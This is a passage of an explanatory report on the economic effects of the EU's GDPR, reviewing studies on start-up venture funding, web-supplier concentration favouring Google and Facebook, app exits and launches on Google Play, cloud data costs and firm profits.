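American start-ups with European customers also had to comply with the GDPR, and many international firms chose to follow it worldwide because it is cheaper to treat all customers alike. Both facts make the measured gap smaller than the law's true effect.

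Any money that moved from Europe to the United States exaggerates the gap, because the comparison counts it as both a European loss and an American gain. About two-thirds of the deals in the April 2025 sample went to American start-ups. Using that ratio, suppose Europe begins with 100 deals and the United States with 200, and 19 European deals move to the United States. Europe now has 81 and the United States 219, an increase of 9.5 percent. Relative to the American trend, Europe appears to have lost 26 percent of its deals when it has actually lost 19 percent. This is the extreme case, in which every lost deal moves to the United States, so diversion alone could not produce the whole gap. The similar result for the rest of the world is also evidence against a large diversion to the United States in particular.

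The GDPR's impact is also hard to measure because the law took effect across the EU on a single day, whereas American states passed their medical privacy laws in different years. Any other shock to the European economy after May 2018 would look like an effect of the law. Some researchers avoid foreign comparisons. One team compared European hospitals that depended on data to different degrees, and another compared websites with their own traffic a year earlier.

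#### Uneven enforcement

Enforcement varied between countries and over time. By September 2022 Spain had issued 496 fines and Germany 115, while Luxembourg's fines totalled €746 million, the most in the EU. Regulators repeatedly criticised the online advertising industry but did not fine it until the end of 2020. A multinational can also choose its lead regulator through where it puts its European headquarters, and may prefer a country with a weak regulator.

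The venture studies measure how investors reacted to the GDPR when officials had barely begun to enforce it. There had been few fines, so investors were probably responding to the fear of them. Better enforcement might have reduced funding further by raising the cost of ignoring the law, or it might have reduced funding less if early decisions had shown that most start-ups had little to fear.

#### Missing data

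The GDPR also removes some of the evidence that researchers would use to study it. If a website needs consent to record visits, its figures leave out people who refuse. Johnson describes a study in which recorded visits, page views and sales fell by about 12 percent after the law took effect. Some customers may have left, while others may have kept using the sites without being recorded, and the researchers could estimate only a range for each effect.

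This matters less for venture deals, which concern companies and their investors. But the deal databases also have gaps. In the April 2025 sample, about a third of the deals had no recorded amount, so estimates based on the number of deals are more reliable than those based on the amount invested.

Databases also record deals late. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *The Relative Resilience of Venture Capital Deals During COVID-19 So Far* notes that early figures need an adjustment for this lag. Jia, Jin and Wagman compiled the data for their 2018 draft on 1 October 2018, one day after the period they studied. If European deals took longer than American ones to appear in Crunchbase, an American database, the draft would have shown a gap even without the GDPR. Late recording is a poor explanation for the later results because it would make the gap widest in the final months of the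 data, whereas both the 2021 article and the April 2025 paper found the largest fall soon after enforcement began.

The two studies also cover short periods, 11 months of enforcement in the 2021 article and 19 months in the later paper. The researchers say they could not study whether the affected start-ups were later sold or listed on a stock exchange because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted investment everywhere after that.

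### Young firms and entrenchment

The venture studies offer some support for the claim that the GDPR entrenched incumbents, because young firms lost much of their funding. Besides the 30.3 percent fall for firms up to three years old, the number of first funding rounds for EU start-ups fell by 17.8 percent. American investors cut first-time deals by about 23 percent and repeat deals with start-ups whose earlier rounds they had led by about 16 percent. This suggests that the GDPR hurt start-ups without a record more than those an investor already knew.

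The age pattern is less stable than it appears in the published figures. In the 2018 draft, the number of deals fell by 19 percent for the youngest firms and by 29.5 percent for firms more than nine years old, with no significant change for those in between. Wagman told AdExchanger that healthcare firms and mature start-ups seeking large late rounds had the biggest drops, although the published estimates show the largest fall in early-stage deals. Fixed compliance costs cannot easily explain the results for older start-ups, but those results may reflect the small number of deals in those groups.

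These data do not cover incumbents' sales or market shares, so they cannot show whether incumbents gained. A start-up that failed to raise money may have closed, or it may have grown more slowly on its own revenue. Some founders may have started their companies in the United States instead, where they could still compete for European customers. It is unclear whether the loss was permanent, given the partial recovery by the end of 2019.

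Wagman said that European start-ups working on privacy and data security received 50 percent more investments per month after the GDPR was announced, a larger rise than in the United States but too small to make up for losses elsewhere. A rule can create customers for new firms as well as costs, as pollution limits did for makers of filters. Jia and colleagues also concede in the 2018 draft that less investment could benefit society if some of the unfunded start-ups would have done harm.

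The strongest hint of entrenchment in this research may be small firms' dependence on large platforms. When Google or Apple decides how to comply, thousands of start-ups have to adapt, and the platform can shift some of the legal risk onto them. No venture study has measured how much of the fall in funding this dependence caused.

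## European privacy law and concentration among web suppliers, from 2019

The venture studies show that European start-ups received fewer investments after May 2018, but they do not show whether established firms gained. Researchers could study that more directly in the market for web technology, because software can detect which suppliers a website uses.

News sites and online shops usually rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising space, count visitors, host videos or add social media sharing buttons. When someone opens a page, their browser also contacts these suppliers' computers and sends them at least the visitor's IP address. About half the suppliers also place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser later. The GDPR treats IP addresses and cookie identifiers as personal data, so each supplier can create a legal risk for the website.

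### Fewer suppliers, larger shares

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg first posted their study of this market in 2019. *Privacy & market concentration* (2022) gives the fullest account, and the journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), reports the same main results. The study covered the 2,000 most visited websites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world as a whole, more than 27,000 sites in total. Between 23 May and early December 2018, the researchers' software opened each home page 14 times, simulating a visitor in France, and listed the suppliers that the browser contacted.

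In the week after enforcement began, the average number of suppliers per site fell by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. Over the same week, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration rose by 17 percent, from 146 to 171. Johnson and colleagues defined a supplier's market share as its share of all links between websites and suppliers.

Concentration can rise even as use falls. In a hypothetical market, four suppliers have 100 contracts with websites, divided 50, 30, 10 and 10, which gives a concentration index of 3,600. Websites then cancel half their contracts with the two small suppliers, leaving 50, 30, 5 and 5 and reducing total use by 10 percent. The largest supplier now has 50 of 90 contracts, or 56 percent, and the index rises 18 percent to about 4,260, although neither large supplier has won a new customer. If every supplier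 had lost 10 percent of its contracts, the index would have stayed at 3,600.

Google and Facebook also lost customers, but proportionally fewer than most of their rivals. The share of sites using Google Analytics, which counts and describes visitors, fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent, a loss of about 8 percent of its customers. The average loss among suppliers that had served more than 100 sites was 18 percent. Google's share of all links therefore rose from 28.8 to 31.9 percent, and Facebook's from 3.4 to 3.6 percent. Among the remaining suppliers, the index fell by 6 percent, so the gain went to these two companies rather than to large suppliers in general.

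Both changes were largest in advertising:

| Type of supplier | Use after one week | Index after one week | Use at end of 2018 | Index at end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24.1% | +25.3% | −6.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −9.7% | +2.3% | +5.0% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | −10.9% | +5.8% | −1.6% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −11.5% | +3.8% | −3.2% | −3.6% |

The index for advertising was only 348 before the GDPR, far below the level that worries competition authorities. This is partly because sites often use several advertising suppliers, which keeps even Google's share of the links low. When Johnson and colleagues gave each site equal weight and divided that weight equally among its advertising suppliers, the index started at 2,371 and rose by 15 percent. The finding that concentration increased is therefore more reliable than the measured level of concentration.

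The study has no comparison group, a common problem in research on the GDPR, and only one measurement from before the deadline. If sites had already begun cutting suppliers in the spring of 2018, the study would underestimate the fall. Other data on 1,322 of the same sites show almost no change between March and May, which makes early cuts unlikely.

### Why websites kept the largest suppliers

Economists had expected consent rules to favour large firms, because people may agree more readily to share data with a company they know, and a company with many services can ask once for all of them. Johnson and colleagues tested this by comparing the 14 percent of sites that used a standard tool for privacy notices or consent with the rest. The concentration index rose by 25 points in both groups. Few sites showed visitors a list of suppliers, and most contacted their suppliers before the visitor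 had clicked on anything. Consent therefore explains little of the rise in 2018, although it might matter more if sites waited for an answer, as the law requires.

Suppliers' decisions to leave the EU also explain little. Some advertising firms announced that they were leaving, but the largest supplier to vanish from the data in the first week had served only 78 sites. Websites evidently chose which suppliers to drop. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and dropped one, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

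That leaves two explanations that Johnson and colleagues could not separate. Google and Facebook may offer better products, so a site that has to cut its list drops the others first. Or a site may believe that a large supplier is more likely to comply with the law, and more likely to attract the regulator's attention if it does not. The index rose by 19.3 percent among suppliers that probably used personal data and by 5.6 percent among the others. This difference is consistent with both explanations, because sites had more reason to cut suppliers that used personal data, and a larger cut would raise concentration more even if sites cared only about quality.

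Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) explain in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* that, under the law, a website may share responsibility for what a supplier does with visitors' data, and that visitors can sue the website for damages. In 2019, the European Court of Justice held that a site with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible for some of the resulting data processing. A site that cannot assess a supplier's practices can reduce its legal risk by dropping that supplier.

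But in 2018 Google and Facebook were harder to use lawfully in one respect. Neither had joined the advertising industry's standard system for passing on visitors' consent, so a site had to send each of them a separate signal. Sites kept using them anyway, which suggests that product quality, or the lack of a good substitute, mattered a great deal.

### A larger sample and a much smaller effect

Peukert and colleagues found the same pattern with different data, but their estimate of the rise in concentration is about a tenth as large. They followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018, including a year before the deadline. Google's market share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent, and the concentration index rose by 16 points from 951, or 1.7 percent. With Google excluded, the index did not change detectably.

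The two indexes start at different levels mainly because Peukert and colleagues counted Google as one firm, while Johnson and colleagues counted each of its main products separately. This does not explain why the indexes rose by different amounts, because Johnson and colleagues' index still rises by about a fifth when Google counts as one firm.

The more likely reason is that Peukert and colleagues' data mostly cover websites and visitors outside the law's reach. Servers in California collected the data, so websites that treat Americans and Europeans differently would have shown them the American version. About 62 percent of the sites were outside the EU and had no European audience. To test the effect of a visitor's location, Johnson and colleagues opened the sites in their sample from both France and the United States three months after the deadline. The sites used 1.37 more suppliers on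 average when opened from the United States.

The longer record helps show that the GDPR caused the drop. Use of outside suppliers had been growing steadily and fell abruptly at the deadline. It had not fallen when the EU passed the law in 2016, and it did not fall significantly in May 2018 on piracy websites, which ignore the law. Requests to outside suppliers fell by 7.6 percent on European sites with European audiences, and by 2.2 percent on sites that the GDPR did not cover, which fits the habit of following the GDPR worldwide. Peukert and colleagues suggest that the AI Act, which the Commission had then just proposed, could spread in the same way because it too carries heavy fines and applies to foreign firms.

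Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 points in advertising, where suppliers depend on personal data. It fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players and 0.4 points in content delivery, the services that send files to a visitor's browser. A general preference for Google would have raised its share in all four categories, so these results fit an explanation based on legal risk somewhat better than one based on quality alone.

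### Better data on the people who remain

A supplier that loses some of its data may still keep the most valuable part. Aridor, Che and Salz (2023), in *The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry*, studied an intermediary that recorded searches and purchases on online travel sites. The data cover January to July 2018, according to MIT Sloan. After the GDPR required people to opt in, the firm could observe 12.5 percent fewer consumers. It could track the remaining consumers for longer, and their average value to advertisers rose, which offset some of the loss. Cookies lasted 8 percent longer, according to MLex's *Columbia, MIT economists find GDPR makes some consumers easier to track online* (2020).

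The likely reason is that some people had already protected their privacy by deleting cookies. Suppose four people each visit a travel site four times. Two keep their cookies, and the other two delete theirs after every visit. The firm sees what look like ten customers, two with four visits each and eight with one. If the two who delete cookies now refuse tracking instead, the firm sees only the other two, but it has a full history for both and can predict their behaviour better. Aridor and colleagues call this a privacy externality, because one group's choice makes the other group more predictable.

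These results come from one firm and do not directly measure market shares, but they suggest that losing data on people who refuse tracking hurts a supplier less than the number of missing people implies. That helps only suppliers that websites keep using, and the other two studies found that websites were more likely to keep Google.

### A temporary rise and lasting gains

By the end of 2018, the average number of suppliers per site and the overall concentration index had returned to their earlier levels. The rise in concentration lasted no more than about six months, too short a time to count as entrenchment.

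Few rivals left. Between May and December, new suppliers added about 2.0 percent to the original number of links, and suppliers that disappeared took away about the same. As the number of links recovered, sites renewed only a third of those they had cut in the first week, and most of the growth came from new links with existing suppliers. Some small suppliers may therefore have lost customers for good while others gained them.

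The GDPR may also have had a lasting effect on concentration, even though the index returned to its old level. The use of outside suppliers had grown by 6 percent in the year before the law, and in these data concentration tends to fall when use rises, so the index might have been lower by the end of 2018 without the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues place little weight on their later estimates because nobody knows how the market would have developed without the law.

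Counting links is also a poor way to measure market power. A link to Google's advertising platform may earn a site far more than a link to a small rival, and neither study observed prices or revenue. Johnson and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal analysis that found Google's and Facebook's revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018, even though both companies had lost websites as customers.

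### Enforcement and the advertising exception

Advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, had not fully recovered by the end of 2018. Sites used 6.3 percent fewer advertising suppliers than before the GDPR, and the category's concentration index was 6.3 percent higher.

One explanation is that websites cut suppliers when they expect a fine and add them again when they do not. An earlier draft, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), contains a model of this choice. A website's expected profit is:

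(1 − φ − 0.04α) × R − P

Here R is the site's revenue, which rises as it uses more suppliers, and P is what it pays them. The term φ is the cost of any goods it sells as a share of revenue, and is zero for a news site. The term α is the site's estimate of the probability that a regulator will impose the maximum fine of 4 percent of revenue.

A news site that puts this probability at 25 percent expects to lose 1 percent of its revenue. A supplier that brings in €100 is now worth €99 to the site, which will drop it if it charges €99.50 but keep it if it charges €90. In the model, the suppliers with the highest costs have the smallest shares, and sites drop them first, so concentration rises and falls with the expected risk of a fine.

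The model probably understates the law's effect. In the model, even a fine that is certain to be imposed reduces a supplier's value to a news site by only 4 percent, and dropping a supplier does not make a fine less likely. Under shared liability, however, each extra supplier adds to the risk. The 2022 version of the paper leaves out the model and mentions weaker expectations of enforcement only as a possible reason for the recovery.

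There is some evidence that the size of the possible fine mattered. Sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many suppliers as sites whose visitors were mostly in the EU. The maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked as large a fine as the others for much less European business.

Advertising may also have recovered more slowly for reasons unrelated to enforcement. It depends heavily on personal data, and sites used more suppliers for advertising than for anything else, so they had more to cut. Two later events help show whether enforcement mattered, because they brought the GDPR back to websites' attention.

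In the autumn of 2020, many sites adopted a revised version of the advertising industry's consent system, which required them to review their suppliers. Between August and October, use fell by 7 percent and the index rose by about 15 percent. France's privacy regulator published specific rules on cookies in October 2020 and began to enforce them on 1 April 2021. In the four weeks around that date, use fell by 3.6 percent and the index rose by 5.9 percent, from 179 to 190. Both levels were above the 2018 peak of 171, though the comparison is rough because the scans did not reach exactly the same sites each time.

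The French case is the most relevant to the argument about clear rules. In 2018, websites did not know how regulators would judge their use of suppliers, and they might have preferred well-known ones for that reason. By April 2021, French sites had detailed instructions and months of notice, yet concentration rose again, and the rise was larger relative to the fall in supplier use than in 2018. The regulator's threat of fines also became more credible at the same time, so the result does not isolate the effect of clarity. But it suggests that clear instructions will not protect small suppliers if the rule still gives their customers a reason to use fewer suppliers.

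## European privacy law and the app market, from 2022

Websites restored most of their links to outside suppliers within months of the GDPR taking effect, but the supply of smartphone apps did not recover as quickly. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store, the main shop for Android phones, from July 2016 to October 2019. They found that more than a third of available apps left when the law took effect and that launches of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent, with a margin of error running from roughly 30 to 60 percent. They calculate that in the long run app use would fall by 30.6 percent and consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, by 32 percent. The study was still a working paper in November 2026 and had not been published in a journal.

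Google publishes no full list of the apps in its store. The researchers searched for the apps they knew, added every similar app that Google suggested, and repeated this until only new releases came up. They then checked the list every quarter. Only 44 percent of apps entered the data in the quarter they launched. Because the rest were found later, launches would seem to fall towards the end of the data even if the true number had not changed. To avoid this, the researchers compared apps they had found equally soon after launch.

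### Launching an app and keeping one

In the study's model, a developer forecasts an app's revenue, r, which is the true figure, ρ, plus an error, ε. The developer launches the app if the forecast exceeds the cost of development, C₀:

r = ρ + ε > C₀

The GDPR raises the cost to C₁ and cuts revenue by Δ, because it limits how developers can use personal data to sell advertising. The condition becomes:

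r − Δ > C₁

The developer of an existing app has already paid to build it and knows what it earns, so they keep it if ρ − Δ exceeds the cost of making it comply.

Suppose the law raises the cost of developing an app from €8,000 to €9,000 and cuts its revenue by €1,500. A new app is then worth launching only if it would have been expected to earn at least €10,500 under the old rules, up from €8,000. If an existing app needs €1,000 of work to comply, the law costs it €2,500 in total, so it stays on the market if it would have earned another €5,000 but is withdrawn if it would have earned another €2,000.

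The model predicts that launches can fall before the law takes effect, because a new app earns most of its money later. Withdrawals should come when the law takes effect, since developers have no reason to give up the income sooner. In the data, withdrawals rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the second quarter of 2018. The apps that left in the three quarters around the deadline made up a third of the store but only about 3.3 percent of use.

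### Why lost launches could matter more

Developers do not know how an app will do when they decide whether to launch it. If 1 app in 100 succeeds and nobody can predict which, cutting launches from 1,000 to 528 reduces successes from 10 to about 5. If developers could predict this, they would drop 472 apps that were going to fail anyway, and users would lose hardly anything.

Janßen and colleagues tested which case is closer to reality. If success is completely unpredictable, the use of newly launched apps should fall by the same proportion as launches. Google reports installations only in broad bands, so they measured use by the number of new user ratings. Relative to the number of Android users, the use of new apps fell by 45.3 percent, close to the 47.2 percent fall in launches. Without adjusting for the growing number of users, it fell by 32.4 percent.

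The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7 percent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0 percent. Both falls are large but smaller than the fall in launches, which suggests that developers have some idea of what will succeed.

### Cost and clarity in a survey of developers

In October 2019 the researchers surveyed about 650 German app developers. They asked about cost and clarity separately, which few studies of the GDPR do. Administrative burden was a challenge for 85 percent of the developers, additional cost for 48 percent, and not knowing the details of the rules for 36 percent. Most of the costs the developers named, such as staff, equipment and outside advisers, are fixed compliance costs.

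One in seven developers had withdrawn an app because of the law. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022) repeats this figure, but the study's appendix describes these withdrawals as temporary. Only 6.5 percent of developers had permanently deleted an app, and 8.6 percent had decided not to launch one they had prepared.

The answers suggest that burden was a more common problem than lack of clarity, but the two overlap, because developers could choose several answers and some of the administrative work consists of finding out what the law means. One developer removed several small apps both to limit risk and because the legal situation was uncertain.

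Two other figures suggest that confusion was more widespread than the 36 percent implies. About 62 percent of developers said they collected no personally identifiable data. If the same people answered both questions, at least three quarters of this group must also have complained of administrative burdens, although the law should impose few duties on developers who hold no personal data. Some may not have known how little of the law applied to them. Others may have collected data, such as advertising identifiers, without realising that it counts as personal.

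Developers also seem to have made little use of the two years' notice. The researchers searched online forums for Android developers and found almost no discussion of the GDPR before 2018. Venture investors were similarly slow to react.

The survey covers one country and misses developers who had already given up. Almost 40 percent of respondents made apps as a hobby, and a hobbyist may abandon an app over paperwork that a company would barely notice.

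### Did Google remove the old apps?

Oxford computer scientists Kollnig and Binns (2022) dispute the study's explanation in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*. They argue that Google was clearing out old and poor-quality apps in 2018, that there was no similar fall in Apple's App Store, and that Europe provides too little of the industry's revenue for a European law to have had such an effect. Their argument is strongest as an explanation for the apps that disappeared.

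Daily counts show that the number of apps began to fall in late March 2018, when 116,654 disappeared in a single day. Another half a million disappeared by the end of April. The total then held steady for about a month before falling by another 750,000 between 19 May and October. Thousands of developers acting separately are unlikely to have withdrawn so many apps on one day in March, so Google probably removed them. By these figures, nearly half of the apps lost by October had disappeared before 19 May.

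Google's statements support only part of the argument. Kollnig and Binns say that Google removed apps that failed to meet a new technical standard announced in December 2017. But in the announcement, *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*, Cunningham (2017) told developers that the standard would not affect existing apps they were no longer updating. The standard applied to new apps from August 2018 and to updates from November 2018, after most of the missing apps had disappeared.

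Google also policed its store more strictly in other ways. Ahn (2019), a Google Play manager, reports in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2018* that app suspensions rose by more than 66 percent that year. Google had taken down about 700,000 apps in 2017. If removals grew at the same rate, Google removed roughly 460,000 more apps in 2018 than in 2017. Janßen and colleagues counted 1.1 million extra exits in the year around the deadline. Some of the 460,000 would never have appeared in their study, because Google can remove an app before a quarterly check finds it. So the known increase in policing accounts for less than half of the extra exits, unless Google left a separate purge out of its figures.

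The number of apps in Apple's store was flat in the second quarter of 2018, then resumed an earlier decline. Apple's store is a poor comparison group for old apps, though Kollnig and Binns treat it as a natural one. Apple charges developers $99 a year, whereas Google charges $25 once, so an app could stay in Google's store for years after its developer had lost interest. Apple had also been removing outdated apps since 2016 (MacRumors, 2018). Many of the apps that the GDPR would have pushed out of Apple's store had probably already left.

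Janßen and colleagues point out that 29.7 percent of apps requesting sensitive data, such as a phone's location or contacts, left the market within a quarter, compared with 15.6 percent of other apps. The GDPR could explain this difference, but Google was also acting against apps that collected such data without a privacy policy. In the year after the deadline, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers left, and the figures for six distant countries, including India and Japan, ranged from 37.7 to 50 percent. The researchers conclude that the law affected apps worldwide, but a worldwide purge by Google would have produced the same pattern.

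Google has since shrunk its store this much on its own. The number of apps fell from about 3.4 million at the start of 2024 to 1.8 million by April 2025 after Google tightened its quality rules, according to Android Authority (2025). Apple's store grew slightly over the same period, according to 9to5Google's *Google Play Store clean-up sees millions of apps removed*.

The claim that the GDPR drove out a third of all apps is therefore the weakest of the study's results. In the survey, 6.5 percent of developers had deleted an app for good, which also suggests a smaller effect. ITIF nevertheless chose the one-third figure as its fact of the week. Joel Waldfogel, who co-wrote the study, accepts in the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022) that Google did some cleaning up, and says the exits matter little because so few people used the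 apps.

### Did the law reduce launches?

Stricter screening could explain why developers launched fewer new apps, though a purge of old apps could not. According to Ahn, Google rejected over 55 percent more submissions in 2018 than the year before. The new technical standard for new apps also took effect in August 2018, three months after the GDPR, so a comparison of launches before and after the law includes the standard's effect. Kollnig and Binns add that Google changed its search system that year, and some developers then reported sudden falls in downloads.

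The researchers answer that launches also fell by half on Apple's store, which Google does not control. This is less convincing than it seems, because Apple's own restrictions on copycat apps and apps made from commercial templates gave launches there a separate reason to fall. Appfigures' *iOS Developers Ship 29% Fewer Apps In 2017, The First Ever Decline* reports that launches fell by 29 percent on Apple's store in 2017 but rose by 17 percent on Google's. Developers for both stores faced the same approaching law, so it cannot easily explain the difference.

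The 40 percent fall in successful launches is better evidence that screening was not the only cause. Spam and crude copies presumably seldom reach 100,000 installations, so rejecting more of them should have left the number of popular new apps almost unchanged.

Kollnig and Binns also point out that Europe accounted for less than 18 percent of revenue on Google's store in 2018. If an app would earn €10,000 worldwide, including €1,800 in Europe, and compliance would cost €3,000, its developer should launch it everywhere except Europe and keep €8,200. Yet the study found that apps missing from the German version of the store were also missing from versions outside Europe.

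One reply is that the 18 percent seems to count only user spending, while advertising brought in more than two-thirds of app revenue. Another is that most apps earn too little to justify preparing a separate version for the rest of the world. An app that later succeeds can look just as unpromising before its launch.

The GDPR probably reduced app launches, since fewer popular new apps appeared and developers reported shelving finished ones. But the 47.2 percent estimate has no comparison group and counts the whole change after May 2018 as the law's effect. Google also became stricter in the same months, so the true effect was probably smaller.

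### How much users lost

The estimated loss to users depends on app launches, so the purge of old apps does not directly undermine it. Janßen and colleagues took the apps available in the second quarter of 2017, removed 47.2 percent of them at random, and calculated how well the others would replace them. Over 500 repetitions, consumer surplus fell on average from $45.0 billion to $30.6 billion a quarter.

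This prediction is for the long run, when all the apps launched before the GDPR have left the market. The average app in the data was about a year and a half old, and a tenth were nearly four years old or more, so the full loss would take years to appear. A rise of about 16 percent in app downloads during 2018, which Kollnig and Binns cite against the study, does not contradict it.

The result depends on how easily users can switch to another app. The model expresses this as a number from 0, where apps are poor substitutes for each other, to 1, where they are perfect substitutes. The main estimate is 0.36. The researchers also tried other assumptions:

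| Assumption | Long-run loss of consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 32 percent |
| Apps are slightly poorer substitutes (0.25) | About 34 percent |
| Apps are much closer substitutes (0.75) | About 13 percent |
| A third of apps are missing, instead of 47.2 percent | About 20 percent |
| Developers can partly predict success | 17.5 percent |

The 17.5 percent estimate is more plausible than the headline figure of 32 percent because it accounts for the smaller fall in successful apps, which implies that developers' forecasts correlate weakly (0.12) with actual quality. If Google's screening also caused some of the fall in launches, the loss due to the GDPR would be smaller still.

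The main estimate is $28.74 per user per year, but the researchers put little trust in the dollar amounts because they had no reliable way to isolate the effect of an app's price on demand. They also consider whether the store had held too many apps, since every app costs money to develop and some duplicate others. It would have held too many if the true consumer surplus were less than 28 percent of their estimate.

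A gain in privacy partly offset this loss. The average number of sensitive permissions that an app requested fell from 1.42 to 1.32, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. The researchers value the reduction at between $1.13 and $11.25 per user per year, based on earlier studies of what people would pay to avoid such requests. The upper figure is well below the $28.74 loss but not far below the roughly $15.75 that a loss of 17.5 percent would imply.

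Other research by the study's critics suggests that privacy improved only modestly. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found limited change in tracking by outside companies. A few large companies still held most of the capacity to track people.

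## What European privacy law cost large and small firms, 2022 to 2026

The app study mainly concerns products that developers never launched. Other researchers have used cloud-computing records, company accounts and a German survey to measure what the GDPR cost firms that stayed in business. They estimate that the average cost was small, and most find a heavier burden on small firms.

### Less storage and less computing

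*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2026) uses seven years of records from a large cloud provider, which rents storage and computing power to other firms. The records show how many gigabytes each customer stored every month and how much computing it bought. The researchers compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 that used only American ones, allowing for industry and earlier usage. They excluded firms that used both, because the GDPR may cover only part of their data.

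In the second year of enforcement, European firms stored about 23 percent less data and did about 14 percent less computing, relative to American firms. The researchers reported these gaps as 26 and 15 percent because they used a logarithmic scale. The gaps in the first year were about half as large. European firms did not necessarily delete any data. According to Martin and von Grafenstein's 2026 review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, European demand for cloud services quadrupled between 2018 and 2022, but American demand apparently grew even faster.

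Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the GDPR caused the gap. AI uses a lot of cloud computing, and American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while European investment stagnated. They also find it implausible that manufacturers cut storage the most (by 40 percent on the logarithmic scale), since German surveys suggest the law affected other industries more. Demirer and colleagues reply that manufacturers hold more data than people assume and may find it easier to do without some of it.

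The cloud records cannot settle this because they do not show what the data were or how firms used them. But the two groups had followed similar trends before 2018, and an American AI boom should have opened a wider gap in computing than in storage. The gap was wider in storage, so AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The effect on total costs

Demirer and colleagues estimated the cost of these changes with a production function, an equation that relates what a firm uses to what it makes. In their model, a firm first combines stored data with computing to produce what they call information, such as a sales forecast. It then combines that information with labour, machinery and other inputs to make its product.

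The first stage depends on how easily a firm can replace data with computing when data become more expensive. The researchers estimated this elasticity of substitution from firms' responses to changes in cloud prices. It ranged from 0.32 for manufacturers to 0.44 for software firms, which means that firms mostly need data and computing together. At 0.4, a 10 percent rise in the price of storage relative to computing lowers the ratio of storage to computing by only about 4 percent.

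The researchers then inferred the law's cost from firms' behaviour. Suppose that a European firm's ratio of storage to computing falls by 8 percent after the law takes effect, while cloud prices and the ratios of similar American firms stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.4, the firm is behaving as if data had become about 22 percent more expensive. The average estimate across European firms was 22.4 percent. This increase represents costs such as better security, answering people's requests for their data, and the risk of a fine, rather than a higher bill from the cloud provider.

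Total production costs rose far less:

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in the cost of information | Information as a share of spending | Rise in total production costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 0.08% |

Data make up 23 percent of the cost of information, and computing makes up the rest. The law raises a software firm's information costs by 5.3 percent, but information is only about an eighth of its total costs, so total costs rise by about 0.7 percent, with a range of 0.29 to 1.57 percent. Across the three industries, the increase comes to about €18 billion a year. These totals are rough because they rely on industry surveys and on French estimates from 1995 to 2007.

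The cost of data rose by 28.6 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and by about 14 percent for the largest fifth. So variable compliance costs can also weigh more on small firms. If small and large service firms spent the same share of their budgets on data, the law would have added about 0.2 percent to a small firm's total costs and 0.1 percent to a large one's. The estimated rise in data costs also includes costs that firms feared the law might impose. A small firm facing a possible €20 million fine may have stored less data partly because it could not tell how regulators would act.

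Martin and von Grafenstein object that the GDPR regulates computing with personal data as well as storing it, so the ratio between the two cannot measure the law's cost. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that if the cost of computing also rose, their method captures only the difference between the two increases, and the true cost is higher. This may partly explain why manufacturers, which made the largest cuts in both storage and computing, have the smallest estimated cost.

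The study's most important limit is that it leaves out fixed costs, which give a firm no reason to store less data and so don't show up in the cloud records. The cost estimates also cover only firms that used the cloud both before and after May 2018, so they exclude start-ups that closed because of the law or never opened.

### Profits and firm size

Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, used company accounts, which include fixed costs, to compare firms in 61 countries by the share of output that each country's industry sold to the EU before the GDPR. They estimated that the law cut exposed firms' profits by 8 percent and their sales by 2 percent.

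Two of the three authors, Frey and Presidente, later published a narrower estimate in *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (2024). They counted only sales to European consumers, because the law concerns personal data. They also removed EU firms from the main sample, because they wanted to adjust for the state of the European economy, which includes EU firms' own results. This left 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries outside the EU. Across all industries, they found no significant effect. Profits fell by 2.1 percent at technology firms in industries with well above-average exposure to European consumers, while sales did not change.

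The 2.1 percent therefore mainly describes a European law's effect on foreign technology firms. When Frey and Presidente ran the calculation for EU firms alone, they again found an effect on profits but not on sales. They do not claim that the link is causal, since exposure to European consumers may be correlated with something they could not observe. They have also replaced the 8 percent figure, so it should no longer be cited as their estimate.

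Sales held steady, which suggests that firms paid more to comply and did not lose customers. One-off expenses rose by more than a fifth at the exposed technology firms, and wage bills by about a tenth, but ordinary operating expenses did not change. The effect on profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019, and Frey and Presidente conclude that most of the cost was probably temporary. But the 2019 data contain only about half as many observations as a normal year, and 2020 has almost none, so the loss may have faded or there may have been too little data to detect it.

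A cost increase of well under 1 percent can reduce profits by a larger percentage. If a software firm has sales of €100 million and costs of €90 million, a 0.62 percent rise in costs reduces its €10 million profit by about €560,000, or 5.6 percent. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from comparing percentages of different things, such as costs and profits.

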